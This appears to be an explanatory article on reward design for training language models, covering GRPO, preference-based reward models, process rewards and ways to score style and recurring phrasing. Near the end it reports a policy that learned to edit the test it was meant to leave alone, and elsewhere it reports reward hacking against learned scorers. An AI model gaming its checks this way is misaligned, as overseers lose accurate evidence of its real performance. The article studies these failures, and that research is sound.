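# Scoring whole responses or only final answers: reward models for output quality beyond correctness

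## Rewards for the final answer and rewards for the whole response

Developers use reinforcement learning, among other methods, to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions, solves problems and holds a conversation. The model receives a *prompt*, which is a question or instruction, and writes a *response*, which is all the text it gives back. A scorer gives the response a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from older work on games and robots for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

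*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how training language models differs from older reinforcement learning. One prompt and one response make up a complete episode, so the reward usually comes once, for the entire text, rather than after every move. The developer also has to decide what to reward, because a letter of advice or a proof has no built-in score as a game does. A developer can reward a response for ending in the right answer, for being good throughout, or for some mixture of the two.

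Many recent models write out long reasoning before the text that the user sees. "Response" normally means only the visible text, but some of the scorers described below also take the reasoning as input.

### One step of training

A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each. The result is the response's *advantage*:

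Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a maths problem and only one is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25, so the right solution has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right solution and lowers it for every token in the other three. Real runs are larger. Each training step for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same company's reasoning model, used 32 questions with 16 responses to each.

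The original formula also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in this example gives +1.73 and −0.58. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave out the division. The choice matters when the reward comes from a learned scorer, because dividing gives every group the same spread. If half the responses in a group score 0.51 and half score 0.49, dividing makes that gap count as much as the gap between right and wrong.

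To limit each update, GRPO also clips the change in probabilities that a single update can reward and penalises the policy for drifting too far from a reference model. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

Rewarding only the final answer is simple, but *VeriGate* (2026) identifies two problems with it. Every step of a response gets the same advantage, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number by luck is reinforced as much as the number itself. And when all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If sixteen solutions to an easy problem are all correct, for example, a right-or-wrong reward does not train the policy to favor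 the clear ones over the barely readable ones.

### What the scorer reads, and how the score is made

The contrast between final answers and whole responses runs together two separate choices. A developer has to decide what the scorer reads. The developer also has to decide whether a fixed program computes the score or a learned model produces it. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, keep similar distinctions apart in their survey, and all four combinations are possible:

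| | The scorer reads only the final answer | The scorer reads the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| A program computes the score | It compares a number with the answer key | It checks that the text follows a required format |
| A learned model produces the score | It decides whether an answer agrees with a reference answer | It rates how helpful the response is |

*DeepSeek-R1* gives examples of three of them. For maths problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the answer. This is an *outcome-only reward*, which depends only on whether the final result is correct. It is also a *verifiable reward*, which comes from a program or a check against a known answer. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable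 rewards (RLVR).

Some verifiable rewards don't depend on the outcome. DeepSeek also rewarded the policy for enclosing its reasoning between designated tags. Later, because the reasoning kept mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, so reasoning with a tenth of its words in the wrong language would earn 0.9. The programs that compute these rewards check the form of both the hidden reasoning and the visible text, but not whether the answer is right. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result more readable.

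*DeepSeek-R1* does not use a language model to check only the final answer. Such a check is useful where an exact comparison fails, for instance when the key has "0.5" and the policy has written "one half". The closest example is in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solutions with reference solutions, though it did this to evaluate models rather than train one, and Gemini also judged the reasoning. A check of the final answer alone gives an outcome-only reward, even when it is done by a neural network that can make mistakes.

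For general questions with no answer key, DeepSeek trained a model to predict which of two responses is more helpful and used its score as the reward. A *response-level reward model* is a learned scorer that takes a whole response and returns one judgement of its quality. DeepSeek's helpfulness model evaluated only the visible summary, to interfere less with the reasoning behind it, while a separate safety model evaluated the reasoning as well. Both output only numbers, whereas other response-level reward models write out a judgement first or mark the response against a list of criteria.

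A scorer can take a whole response as input and still provide no information about how well it is written, if nobody labelled the training data for writing quality. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* took in complete solutions, but its training labels came from a rule that checked the answer, so its score was an estimate of correctness.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A *process reward* scores each intermediate step of reasoning separately. Papers define this score differently. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it is the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct final answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for that probability from labels for whether the step itself is correct. The two can disagree, since a correct step may not lead to a correct answer. When *DeepSeekMath*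 combined process rewards with GRPO, a token's advantage became the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in the same response no longer all had the same advantage.

The best-known evidence for process rewards comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The paper compared three series of reward models trained on the same solutions to maths problems, with between 1 and 200 solutions sampled per problem. The first series learned from a label for each step and the second from a single verdict on each solution, both supplied by a larger reward model. The third learned from a check of the final answer. Each model was tested on picking the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on single verdicts also did better than those trained on final-answer checks. The paper's explanation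 is that a final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning.

How often a correct answer comes with unsound reasoning, or the reverse, depends on the task and the model. The 2023 authors thought their dataset arguably exaggerated the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found such mismatches extremely rare in the models it tested on 500 maths problems. Picking the best of many finished solutions also demands less of a scorer than training a model against it. Liu and colleagues find the advantage of process rewards less clear in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores give the policy more errors to exploit.

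Process rewards score whether each step of the reasoning is sound or promising, so they cover more than the final answer. They cannot replace a judgement of the whole response, because a solution can pass at every step and still be padded, badly organised or written for the wrong reader.

### The trouble with "outcome reward model"

In the research literature, some authors use "outcome reward model" to mean a checker of final answers, but the term does not always mean that. An outcome reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a verifier's judgment of the final answer, and *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes outcome reward models as judging by the final output alone.

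Much of the literature uses the label more loosely. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies it to the standard model that gives one score to a completed text, typically learned from human preferences. For Liu and colleagues, the score may represent correctness, human preference or a task-specific quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses one definition for all tasks, in which the model scores the complete response. This means an exact match in maths and code, and a learned model for open-ended tasks.

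Lambert also records a more technical sense of "outcome reward model". In 2021 work on grade-school maths, researchers trained a model to predict, at each token of a solution, whether the solution would end in the right answer. They copied the same label onto every token. The name dates from 2022, and later authors also used it for variants with different architectures and losses.

Liu and colleagues report that outcome-level rewards can outperform process rewards in reinforcement learning, but their definition of "outcome-level" includes preference models as well as scorers of correctness. Readers can tell which kind a scorer is from the labels used to train it. A scorer trained only on whether the answer was right approximates an outcome-only reward, while one trained on which response people preferred is a response-level model of quality, whatever it is called.

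### From choices to scores

Preference labels are choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of response A beating response B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. If a response's strength is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes

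P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

To obtain the scores, developers usually take a language model and replace its next-word output with a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. A model of this kind is a *scalar reward model*. Training shows it pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one the annotator chose, and minimises

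loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The slope of the loss is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so a choice that contradicts the current scores changes them almost three times as much as one that agrees with them.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also imply 73%. Since the model compares responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change the loss. A score of 2.0 on one prompt is therefore not evidence of a better response than a score of 1.0 on another. As *DeepSeekMath* points out, GRPO suits this kind of scoring well. It subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the prompt's constant.

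The loss also ignores how strongly annotators prefer a response and why. Annotators often say how strong their preference is, but common practice keeps only which response they chose. According to Lambert, Meta added a term for the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. The loss is also the same whether an annotator chose a response for its accuracy or its pleasant tone.

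### From preferences to verifiable rewards

Learned scorers came first. Lambert traces them mainly to a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games and a model learned a reward from their choices. Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019, then to summaries, and by 2022 to following instructions in general. That year, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe of training a language model on examples of good answers, fitting a reward model to human comparisons, and then training the language model against the reward model. ChatGPT used the same methods with small changes to how OpenAI collected the data.

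Training shifted toward verifiable rewards in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, the research institute Ai2 trained Tülu 3, an openly documented model, on about a million preference pairs and then, in a short stage, on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek then made verifiable rewards central to its training. Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned only from rule-based rewards for correctness and format, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen policies raise their scores from such models without improving, a failure known as *reward hacking*, and because retraining the reward models to keep up would have required more computation.

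R1-Zero's responses were also hard to read and switched between languages, and the model did poorly at writing and open-domain questions. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company brought back learned reward models for general prompts, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

That division of labour has largely held. Baldo and colleagues call verifiable rewards the standard in 2026, but argue that preference models remain valuable where quality can't be checked by a program or fully written down. Essay feedback is one such task, and *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) uses a weighted list of criteria for it because a single right-or-wrong rule would be too coarse. Research reports are another. In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note that readers judge reports on qualities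 such as insight and critical analysis, and regard building reward models that capture these qualities as an unsolved problem. For their own work on clinical counselling, Baldo and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model fitted to clinical psychologists' judgements, in which a higher score means a psychologist would be more likely to choose that reply.

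## Style, structure and recurring patterns as kinds of quality

A response can give the right answer for the right reasons and still be badly written. The wording may be pompous, or the answer may be split under four headings when one sentence would do. The response may also open with the same phrase as the last fifty, a fault that readers can find only by comparing responses.

### What counts as style, structure or pattern

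*Style* covers a response's wording, tone and density (how much the reader learns per sentence). *Structure* covers the order of the material and its layout, including paragraphs, headings and lists. A *pattern defect* is a habit, such as a stock opening or phrase, that may be harmless in one response but is a fault when it recurs across many.

Researchers draw these lines slightly differently. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the requirements in writing prompts into content, style, format and length. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) classifies density under useful information rather than style. Either classification makes sense, since padding wastes the reader's time and also consists of words that an editor could cut. A developer who scores usefulness and style separately has to avoid penalizing a response twice for the same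 padding.

As a rough test, an editor could fix these faults without adding, removing or changing a claim, but couldn't fix hidden errors of substance that way. A student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes has the right answer but a wrong argument, which rewording can't fix. A response that gives the correct maximum daily dose of a painkiller but omits the lower limit for people with liver disease needs another claim, yet an outcome-only reward would accept it, as it would the student's answer.

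Poor selection is a less obvious case for the test. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a missing section of a computer science paper. The models tended to pack in accurate details from elsewhere in the paper, so the section became a condensed version of the whole. Every sentence in such a section may be true and well phrased, but the fault is still one of substance under the test, because an editor would have to delete claims to fix it.

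### Hard cases

Shaib and colleagues' guide for annotators treats excessive bullet points as a sign of formulaic writing. But a scorer needs to see the prompt to judge a bulleted list, which would suit a comparison of five phones but not a letter of condolence. The marking rules in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) similarly allow repeated wording in a list if the items differ in substance. They penalize a response to a question about a painting's name if it gives the title and artist in a heading and then repeats both in a list of "Basic Information".

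An opening word is harder to judge, even alongside the prompt, because the fault may be how often it recurs across responses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these responses were truthful, and a reader who saw only one would have no complaint, since "Unfortunately" is a good way to begin bad news.

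Hedges can affect both style and substance. If a response says that two medicines are "generally" safe together, a pharmacist reads "generally" as a warning that exceptions exist, while a patient who wanted a yes or no may read it as filler. Shaib and colleagues list overconfidence under tone but note that it can overlap with factual error. By the editor's test, a hedge that reflects real uncertainty is part of the claim, so deleting it makes the response less accurate. Repeating the same hedge in every paragraph is a fault of style, and *Beyond Correctness* marks down repeated disclaimers as repetition. Only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the uncertainty is real, so a scorer that rewards confident prose without that knowledge may reward errors.

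### Why one response at a time is not enough

Most response-level scorers take one prompt with either a single response or a pair of responses. Neither input shows how often the policy does something in other responses.

Suppose a scorer gives 0.02 more to responses that open with "Certainly", and half of the sixteen responses in a GRPO group open that way. If the responses are otherwise equal in quality, the eight with "Certainly" get an advantage of +0.01 and the others get −0.01. The update makes the opening more likely, whether the policy currently uses it in 1% of its responses or in 90%.

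The average reward from the habit is 0.02 × p, where p is the share of responses that contain it. Because this reward is linear in p, a fixed bonus favours always using the word and a fixed penalty favours never using it. Readers want something in between, because the word barely irritates them when it is rare, but their irritation grows quickly once it is very common. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model may hold p at some middle value, but that value depends on the reference model's habits and the size of the penalty, not on what readers will tolerate.

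Penalising a habit also has no effect when every response in the group shares it. If all sixteen responses open with "Certainly", a scorer that penalises the word lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the penalty. Training therefore doesn't discourage the word until the policy happens to produce a response without it.

A scorer therefore needs outside information about what is common. A developer can supply a list of overused phrases or statistics on human writing, or show the scorer many responses together. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* takes the last approach, using GPT-4o to rate batches of responses from 0 to 1 for templated structure and for repeated openings and closings. The researchers used these ratings to inspect trained policies, not as a reward. A judge model may also have learned from its training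 text which phrases are typical of older models, but that would not cover a habit that a new policy has just developed.

### Asking readers to mark "slop"

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems AI-generated. To make it measurable, Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as language technology, writing and philosophy to define it. They used the answers to build a guide with seven categories: relevance, density, factuality, bias, structure (repetition and formulaic patterns), coherence and tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles written by people and by models, as well as short answers to search queries. They said whether each text was slop and highlighted the faulty passages.

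All three editors marked the same 45 articles and 10 answers. They hardly agreed on the yes-or-no question. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Gwet's AC₁, which is more reliable when one label is rare, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed more on where the faults were. Between 64% and 80% of highlighted passages overlapped with another editor's, although this figure is not corrected for chance.

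Agreement also varied by category. AC₁ was 0.75 for factuality and 0.73 for bias, but only 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure. The gap was smaller by κ, which was 0.18 for factuality, 0.13 for structure and 0.01 for tone. The editors were experienced, shared a guide and held several rounds of discussion, but they still disagreed widely about style. A reward model that learns from one person's labels will therefore partly learn that person's taste. One of the three editors gave most weight to problems with the information, while another's verdicts mainly followed verbosity.

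The overall "slop" label also mixes style with substance. Relevance was its strongest predictor across all the texts, followed by density and tone. A single score would hide how the predictors differ by kind of text. In short answers, the significant predictors were factual errors and structure, while in news they included coherence, tone and density.

Language models did no better as annotators. With the same guide, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini agreed with the human labels at about the level of chance, and they called only 3% to 8% of texts slop, while people called about a third slop. The editors agreed too little with one another for any judge to match them closely, but the models also missed most of what people objected to. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one category at a time, it found faults in 80% of news articles, close to the human figure of 82%, with a precision of 0.81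 and a recall of 0.83. Flagging four-fifths of the articles at random would give nearly the same numbers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Counting what models overuse

Annotators who read texts one by one can notice a recurring phrase only if they remember it from elsewhere. Counting avoids the need for memory. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each of several models write 2,000 pieces of fiction and calculated, for each word or phrase p,

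ρ(p) = frequency of p in the model's text / frequency of p in human text

The human text used to compare phrases came from fiction on Reddit and books on Project Gutenberg, while the frequencies of single words came from a general database. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. After common words such as "against" were removed, the words "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" appeared in sequence 1,192 times as often as in human text. Models from the same family tended to overuse the same phrases, but these differed between families, so a list made for one model may not suit another.

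A phrase can be much more common in a model's writing than in human writing without bothering readers much. If people use a phrase once in 100 million words and a model uses it once in 100,000, the model uses it 1,000 times as often, yet a reader would meet it only about once in a novel. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were only 6.3 times as common in some models' writing as in human writing, but people use that construction often enough for a sixfold increase to be conspicuous.

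Models do pick up such constructions, but the reason is less certain. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines emphatic self-correction, as in "good, indeed excellent", and suggests that preference training is probably the main source of its overuse. The paper calls this an inference because it compares tuned models only with human writing, not with models from before the tuning.

A ratio also cannot show whether a particular use is a fault. Paech and colleagues address this with a filter that runs while the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the filter returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies its probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, and samples again. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. The word starts with a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely word, "mural", has 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the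 filter cuts "tapestry" to 0.0099, still about twenty times the probability of "mural". The sampling method discards any candidate with less than a tenth of the most likely word's probability, so "tapestry" stays. In a story where several other words would fit, one of them would probably replace it.

Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma to avoid the listed patterns, using a method that mainly adjusts the token where each pattern would begin. This removed 83% to 92% of the patterns, depending on the length of the list. A GPT-5 judge's score for writing quality barely changed, from 67.8 before training to between 67.3 and 68.9 after. They present this as preserved quality. A stable score is also what one would expect from a judge that reads each story separately and can't see how many others feature Elara, although the filter, which removed every listed pattern, did raise the score. A standard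 form of preference training on the same data removed 80% to 82% of the patterns but lowered the quality score to 54.6 with the longest list.

Counts can also reveal side effects of training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small Qwen model's score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training on a plain rubric reward, in which a judge marks responses against written criteria. The score was 7.5 with a different method that introduced the criteria in stages and compared responses in pairs.

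### Comparing surface features with human writing

Phrase lists miss faults that have no fixed wording, such as sentences that are all the same length. Shaib and colleagues found that features of sentence structure alone could predict the slop label with an AUROC of up to 0.68, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Li and colleagues used surface features like these as part of a reward.

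They did so after finding that ordinary judges favoured model prose. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote missing paper sections and also served as judges. Without a rubric, the judges chose the model's section over the human original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, they chose the model's section every time. Li and colleagues regard these verdicts as mistakes because the originals were expert writing. That assumption is reasonable but not independently established, since they used another language model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, to pick out well-written papers.

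To fix this, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics so that human text would score higher relative to model text. On held-out papers, human text went from 4.2 points below model text to 2.76 points above it. The early rubrics rewarded coverage, while the later ones rewarded selection and economy. Li and colleagues then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on three writing tasks.

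In blind comparisons, the authors preferred the trained model to the original model by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on continuations of public-domain novels. Both studies were small and were run by people with a stake in the method. On Wikipedia articles, the gain was modest, from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where the human-written article scores 10. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak judge during training.

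The story model also developed a fault that its rubric score did not show. Its average sentence doubled in length, from 13.4 words to 27.1, when the human average was 17.1. In response, Li and colleagues added a program that measures 12 features of each passage, among them paragraph count, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation and the share of dialogue. For each feature the program calculates

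z = |model's value − human value| / σ

The human value comes from the novelist's own continuation of the same passage, and σ is the standard deviation of the feature in human writing. A feature scores 1 if z is at most 1. Beyond that, the score falls in a straight line until it reaches a set minimum at z = 4. The average of the 12 scores is the *surface factor*, and

final reward = rubric reward × surface factor

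Suppose the minimum is zero and σ for sentence length is 5 words. If the novelist averages 17 words per sentence and the model 27, then z is 2 and the feature scores 0.67. If the other 11 features all score 1, the surface factor is 0.97, which lowers a rubric reward of 8 to about 7.8. A single feature can lower the reward by at most a twelfth, so the program mainly penalises passages that differ from human writing in several ways.

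The results for the story task, with a selection of the features, were as follows:

| | Human | Before training | Rubric reward only | Rubric reward × surface factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
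| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Surface factor | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The added program brought sentence length, paragraphs and semicolons much closer to the human figures. Dashes, question marks and exclamation marks stayed far below them, and vocabulary became very slightly less varied. The formula may explain part of this, because if novelists differ widely in how often they use dashes, σ is large and a passage with hardly any still gets nearly full marks.

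The rubric score stayed at 8.2, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the surface factor did no harm. But this also means that the change from 27-word sentences to 20-word ones did not raise the judge's score. The 19-to-1 comparison was between a trained model and the untrained one, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice the improvement either. The human figures come from old novels, so a developer who wanted better emails or summaries would need a different reference.

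Comparing passages with human text gives the scorer some of the outside information it lacks, but the program still marks one passage at a time. It would miss a stock opening phrase, because none of the 12 features measures particular phrases. It would also miss a small, consistent bias. If every passage had sentences 0.9 standard deviations longer than the novelist's, each would get full marks for sentence length, even though the habit would be obvious to anyone who compared a hundred passages.

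## The argument for scoring the whole response

The fact that correct responses can be badly written is not enough reason to change the reward. The argument for adding a response-level reward model to a check of the final answer has four premises:

1. Responses with the same outcome can differ in their worth to the reader.
2. An outcome-only reward gives those responses the same score.
3. Training changes properties that the reward does not score.
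4. A whole-response scorer can tell better responses from worse ones reliably enough to help.

The argument depends on all four. If training on correctness did not change the model's style, for instance, a developer could teach the model to write well first and then train it on correctness without making its writing worse.

### Correct responses of unequal worth

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a faulty function. One response changes two lines, and another replaces the whole function with a new one that passes the same tests. The programmer can check two lines in a minute, but has to study the whole replacement to see whether it still does everything the old function did.

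The premise fails for outputs that no person reads. In one task in *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), a model takes the description of a security flaw and returns the flaw's code in a standard catalogue, such as CWE-787, for other software to use. The answer is only a code, so it has no quality beyond correctness to score.

This exception covers the label but not always the reasoning behind it, since a security analyst may want to know why the model chose that code. The checker may also be another model. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) mainly studied how well smaller models could follow a larger model's solutions, and left legibility for human readers to later work. The premise holds for any response that a person or a model has to follow, which is most of what chatbots and coding assistants write.

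### Equal rewards for clear and bloated answers

Suppose a GRPO group contains four solutions to a maths problem. Two are right, but one takes six clear lines and the other takes two pages of repetition. The mean reward is 0.5.

| Solution | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 1 | +0.5 |
| Right and bloated | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

The update reinforces the bloated solution as much as the clear one, and a group of four correct solutions would provide no training signal.

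This premise follows from the definition of an outcome-only reward, so no experiment could overturn it. But it applies only to responses with the same outcome. Over many groups, training on correctness can improve or worsen the prose, depending on which writing habits correlate with right answers. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are clear, and 60% of the clear ones but only 40% of the bloated ones are right. The mean reward is 0.5, so clear solutions have an average advantage of +0.1 and bloated ones −0.1, and training would favor clear writing. If the percentages were reversed, training would make the policy wordier.

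### Bug fixes that became rewrites

Some of the most direct evidence that unscored properties change comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*. The researchers, at MIT, compared ordinary training on correctness with a method they call VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which also rewards a policy for resembling human work:

R = C × D

C is 1 if the response passes the correctness check and 0 if it fails. D is a second model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the response. This second model, the *discriminator*, trains alongside the policy on human responses and the policy's correct ones, so it can learn to detect new habits as the policy develops them.

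If the discriminator gave the clear maths solution 0.9 and the bloated one 0.3, the four rewards would be 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0. The clear solution would have an advantage of +0.6, the bloated one 0, and the wrong ones −0.3 each. A group of four correct solutions would also provide a training signal, as long as the discriminator scored them differently.

The method also suits pattern defects, which a fixed bonus or penalty handles badly. For a feature found in a share h of human responses and a share p of the policy's, an ideal discriminator gives

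D = h / (h + p)

Suppose people begin 5% of their responses with a certain phrase and the policy begins 45% of its responses with it. D is then 0.10 for a response with the phrase and 0.63 for one without it. Once the policy also uses the phrase 5% of the time, D is 0.5 for both, and the policy no longer gains by avoiding the phrase.

In the first experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair Python programs from coding competitions. They used 22,000 faulty programs for training and 500 for testing, each with tests and a human-written fix. They told every model to correct the code and "not rewrite everything from scratch".

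VARL raised the share of programs repaired from 50% to 65%, and training on correctness alone did about as well. VARL's edits closely matched the human ones in size, measured as the number of tokens inserted or deleted. The correctness-only policy made far larger edits because it had learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite the instruction.

One program in the paper had two mistakes. It stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing, and it used Python's symbol for a bitwise operation where it needed the one for exponentiation. VARL's policy corrected both and changed nothing else. A model fine-tuned to imitate human fixes corrected only the second mistake. The correctness-only policy replaced the whole program with a new one, which was also wrong.

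Since the VARL and correctness-only policies started from the same model, the discriminator probably caused the difference in edit size. The experiment doesn't show why rewriting became more common, though a fresh solution may pass the tests more often than a repair. Damani and colleagues treat small edits as better because human patches are usually small, but they did not ask programmers which patches they would prefer to receive.

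### Stories, and a test the policy could edit

The second experiment used writing prompts from Reddit, with 25,000 human stories for training. Damani and colleagues call the main reward verifiable, but it came from a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each generated story with a human one and chose the better. By the definitions used here, that is a response-level judgement, so the experiment does not test outcome-only training.

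A different judge, GPT-5.5, assessed the trained policies. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, and training on the Gemini judge alone did slightly better. But the policy trained only on that judge wrote stories that had become much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten (one describes air "as soft and airy as a principal cloud"), compared with almost none from the other methods.

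These results support the broader premise that training on any reward can change qualities that the reward doesn't measure. They are also a reason for caution about the proposed remedy, because the reward that produced the ominous stories already scored the whole response.

In the third experiment, the policy had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returned two files, its solution and a test for it, and the reward came from running the test on the solution. The policy was supposed to leave the test unchanged, but the reward didn't enforce this. Training on this reward alone taught the policy to stop attempting the arithmetic and edit the test instead.

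With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the original test. The policy began to cheat around step 30 but soon stopped. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it. The examples it learned from came from another model, o4-mini, and a tenth of them involved cheating, so they did not need to be perfect.

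The result shows that a whole-response scorer can compensate for a flaw in a correctness check. It is weaker evidence that a developer needs such a scorer, because running each solution against the original test would have fixed the same flaw.

### Prose with more difficult constructions

Bug fixes and short stories are special cases, and the trained models were small. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald examined the ordinary prose of nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted constructions that earlier research had linked to difficulty in reading:

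| Construction | Example from a model | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| A thing as the subject of a verb meant for people or animals | "the worksheet hoped to teach" | The subject does not fit the verb literally |
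| A relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks where the clause begins |

They also measured the distance between grammatically linked words and counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large reference collection.

All nine models used more of these rare word pairs than people did, and more mismatched subjects and verbs. Both comparisons used persuasive essays, and the human essays were high-scoring work by American school students. Professional writers might also use rarer word pairs than students do. In conversation, most of the models used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than appear in film and television subtitles. But some of the conversations were about topics such as buying a home, where terms like "money market funds" are hard to avoid.

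To keep the content the same, Clark and colleagues used a model to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the constructions became less common. Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so human prose would probably change somewhat too. But the rare-word measures barely changed for two small Llama models and the base version of Ai2's Olmo, which suggests translation doesn't explain the whole effect.

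Clark and colleagues measured how often the constructions occurred but did not time people reading them. The claim that the models' prose slows readers is an inference from older experiments, and the inference is weak for phrases as familiar as "the job you hate".

Their explanation is that training on maths, code and reasoning favours dense text because nobody in the process has to understand it. They describe the link to verifiable rewards as speculation. Some support for it comes from Olmo, where the effects grow from the base version to the chat version and again to the reasoning version, but these versions differ in more than the reward.

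The experiment they ran tested a narrower claim. A small Qwen model turned structured descriptions of events into sentences, and its reward was

R = C − λ × (number of tokens)

where C is 1 for a correct, properly formed sentence and λ sets the size of a length penalty. Each kind of event allowed two wordings, most of them differing in length, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, even the smallest length penalty made the policy choose the shorter wording almost every time. The habit spread to phrases outside the training data, such as "sure that", but to only one of four less closely related constructions. A length penalty can therefore change grammar, but this doesn't show that a reward for correctness makes prose dense.

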